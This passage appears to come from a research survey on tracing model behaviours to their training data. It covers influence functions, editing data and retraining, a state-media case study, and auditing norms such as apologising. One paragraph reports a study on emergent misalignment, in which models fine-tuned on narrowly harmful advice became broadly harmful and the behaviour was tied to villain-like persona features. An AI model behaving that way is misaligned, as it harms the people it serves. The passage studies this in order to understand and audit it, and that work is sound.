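In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the method on small models. They trained one model on all the training data and a second without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical feature or fact. For test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked whether the method ranked the removed sentences as most influential.

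For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. That share was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for words like "himself", where a simple keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". For some features, the method worked well only when the group compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one that was otherwise the same.

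An auditor could use the same comparison for apologies by subtracting each document's influence on "I can't open that file" from its influence on "I'm sorry, but I can't open that file". Most of the influence that comes from the subject of files should cancel out.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the single reply with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as sycophancy. This makes the ranking of training examples depend less on the wording of one reply. They fine-tuned models on data in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. The trait became weaker in every case. But they ranked only fine-tuning datasets, which are far smaller than a pre-training corpus.

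Scoring 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes. At that speed, scoring OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would take more than a century on the same hardware, so an auditor has to search a sample or filter the corpus first. A faster method measures only how strongly each example activates the trait's direction. It took under a minute per 1,000 examples, but it doesn't estimate how training on an example would change the model.

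Influence scores are estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed a language model's data.

### Changing the data and training again

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a way to test whether particular documents cause a model's behaviour without repeating all of pre-training. A researcher chooses test questions on which the model shows the behaviour, finds documents in one stretch of the training data that might contribute to it, and edits them. The researcher then restarts training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) taken just before that stretch. Apart from random variation, any difference between the new model and the original at the end of the stretch is an effect of the edits.

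One experiment swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, to see how this changed the model's gender bias. A property of the data counts as a cause here if changing it measurably changes the behaviour, even if it isn't the only cause. The edits did not fully account for the behaviours studied, so the matched documents were only part of the explanation.

To trace a norm, editing documents works better than deleting them. Deleting all support pages also removes what the model knew about warranties and routers, so a change in how often it apologises is much easier to interpret if the researcher removes only the apologies from those pages. Another run with an equal number of unrelated edits would show how much of the change is due to chance.

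The main difficulty is timing. By the middle of pre-training, a model has already trained on many apologies, so editing one later stretch of the data may have little effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions for some traits almost at the start of pre-training. To remove a norm that forms that early, a researcher might have to edit the data from near the start and retrain from there, which takes almost as much compute as training a new model.

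Adding a source takes less compute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer tests candidate sources by training small models on a mixture that is half established data and half the new source. The developer could use the same runs to measure apologies as well as skills. But support pages make up under 1% of web text, so their effect could be much smaller at that share than in a run where they make up half the mixture.

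Retraining can also test the results of a search. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied why models trained on narrowly harmful advice become harmful more generally. They found internal features that produced this behaviour when amplified, and ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated those features. The top documents often depicted villains and people seeking domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models harmful, but fine-tuning on requests and replies that a language model had written from the same content did.

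The documents' failure in the test matters because they had seemed like an obvious source. Vetter and colleagues think that the format of a reply, or the phrasing of model-written text, is important. They also searched a substitute corpus, because the models' training data isn't public. For unwritten norms, the result suggests that a document's representation inside the network can resemble a helpful agent's without the document being enough to make a model act like one.

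### State media as a worked case

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines an audit, a text search and extra training to study whether government control of the media affects chatbots. The paper is about political attitudes, but the steps would be the same for a norm.

The audit covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of some language. The group asked four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, political questions about each country in that language and in English. GPT-4o then compared the two answers from each OpenAI model, and Claude Opus those from each Anthropic model, to judge which was more favourable to the country's government and institutions. Each therefore also judged its own answers. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable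 than the English ones. This is a correlation, and people in those countries may write differently about politics for reasons other than press freedom.

The group then looked for state media text in the kind of data used to train models, using China as the example. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from an app that promotes official ideas. They compared these with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, by counting shared sequences of five words. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched. That is 1.64% of the Chinese part, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

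Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest had spread elsewhere, so an auditor who classified documents by website would have missed most of them. The same could happen with help-desk language, which people also use in forum posts and emails.

Commercial developers may not train on CulturaX, so the researchers also tested commercial models. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, so they had probably seen this material in training.

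The audit and the searches could not show that state media had changed the answers, so the group gave Llama 2 13b extra pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents, followed by the same English post-training. The sets were scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media matched to the scripted news by topic and date, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also raised the figure, but by less.

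This experiment established cause, because the group chose the documents and changed nothing else in the procedure. The matched news is an especially useful control because it suggests the scripts had an effect beyond their subject matter. But the experiment shows only that such text can change a model's answers. To show that it did change the answers of GPT-4o or Claude, someone would have to retrain those models without it. Llama 2 had also seen relatively little Chinese, so there was less earlier text to offset the added articles.

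### Why norms are harder to trace

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and mostly limited to one country. English politeness differs in almost every respect. People apologise in many different words across support chats, business emails, letters and novels, and English is the best-represented language on the web.

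This overlap can make a removal test misleading. Suppose that support pages, business emails and removal notices would each be enough to make a model apologise. A researcher who removes any one of them sees no change, so each source seems to have no effect, although the model would stop apologising if all three were missing. The researcher would have to remove sources in combination, and with ten sources there are 1,023 possible combinations.

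Tracing facts presents some of the same problems. In the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the sentences that supported a set of facts lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, partly because models can guess from related text. But a fact at least has a correct answer and names to search for. An apology can be sincere, sarcastic or part of a story, and a search program would have to tell these apart.

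Some norms have no source document. If a model rarely writes thank-yous because a forum's moderators deleted them before anyone scraped it, searching the corpus cannot turn up the deleted comments. An auditor would need the forum's deletion records or an earlier copy of its pages.

The dialogues that the model wrote for itself also make a norm harder to trace. A search that goes straight from the finished model to the corpus skips the frame and the filter, and may attribute to the corpus a norm that came from one of them.

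### A two-stage trace

An auditor can avoid this by tracing the behaviour to the dialogues first, then the dialogues to the corpus. In the first stage, they rank the training dialogues by their influence on apologies in the finished model, remove the highest-ranked ones and fine-tune again. Ranking 10,000 dialogues would take a little over three hours at the speed Kowal and colleagues report. If the dialogues openly contain apologies, this stage may only confirm what a reader would expect. It is more useful for habits that spread from other kinds of content, as when an assistant picks up the traits of characters in stories.

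Before starting the second stage, the auditor should find out how much of the habit came from the corpus rather than from the filter or the frame. The auditor can measure the filter's effect by comparing the share of refusals that include an apology before and after filtering, and the frame's effect by sampling replies to the same requests without it.

In the second stage, the auditor puts the frame back in front of each selected dialogue and asks which corpus documents made the base model likely to write that apology there. Without the frame, the base model might have been continuing a different genre.

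The auditor can sort the resulting list of documents by genre and compare it with the whole corpus. If support pages are 0.8% of the corpus but 8% of the 1,000 most influential documents, they are ten times as common on that list as chance would predict. That would be good evidence that support pages have disproportionate influence, but the other 92% of the list would still need explaining.

Errors build up over the two stages. Suppose 60% of the selected dialogues contributed to the habit, and 35% of the documents found for each dialogue contributed to that dialogue. If the errors are independent, only 21% of the links from behaviour to document are right at both stages. Random errors would mostly blur the differences between genres, but a consistent bias could point to the wrong genre. For example, one common way of scaling influence scores seems to favour very short texts. Sindlinger and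 colleagues found fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." among the top results for facts. If an auditor scored chat messages one at a time, the same bias could make chatrooms look more important than they are.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models that are pre-trained and then fine-tuned. Such calculations normally treat the fine-tuning data as fixed. In self-distillation, the base model writes that data, so a base model trained on a different corpus would have written different dialogues. A document's full effect therefore includes its effect on the dialogues, and to measure it directly, a researcher has to repeat the sampling as well as the training.

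An auditor should also choose the method before seeing the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

### What access an auditor needs

For the corpus, the auditor needs the text, the order in which the model was trained on it, and checkpoints from pre-training. Training can restart properly from a checkpoint only if it includes the optimiser state, which is the running averages that the training program uses to set the size of each update.

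For the dialogues, the auditor needs the frame, the sampling settings, the filter and every sample, including those the developer discarded. Without the discarded samples, nobody can measure what the filter did. Developers have little reason to keep rejected samples, so these are probably the most likely to be missing.

General openness may not give an auditor enough to repeat a training run. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, lets a developer meet its criterion for code access with code that differs from what it used internally, but the auditor needs the original code.

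Several open models provide much of this material. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), anyone can download checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia, along with the Pile in the shuffled form used to train Pythia. *SwaFlow* (2026) offers 386 full training states and the exact data order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage, data mixtures and training code.

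*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete release of post-training material in this group. The release includes the fine-tuning data, a checkpoint for each stage, self-distillation code, and the scored pool of replies from which the team built its preference data. That pool is the nearest public equivalent to a developer's discarded samples. But the team also wrote a charter of principles and used self-distillation to train the smaller model to follow it, so many of that model's norms were written down.

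| Model | What an auditor can use | Main drawback for tracing unwritten norms |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Corpus in training form; checkpoints | Old and weak; no official chat version |
| OLMo 2 | Searchable corpus; checkpoints | Fine-tuning data full of chatbot text |
| SwaFlow | Data order; 386 full training states | An unusual type of language model |
| Instella-MoE | Checkpoints from every major stage; data mixtures | Heavy post-training |
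| Apertus 1.5 | Data and checkpoints for each stage; scored replies | Written charter |

None of these releases includes a chat model made only from a frame and the base model's own dialogues. An auditor would have to make one, which takes little computing power with a model as small as Pythia. They could compare the help-desk, forum and chatroom frames on Pythia and save every sample. They would then have the frames, the filter, the discarded dialogues and a corpus from before ChatGPT. However, Pythia may be too weak to show the subtler norms.
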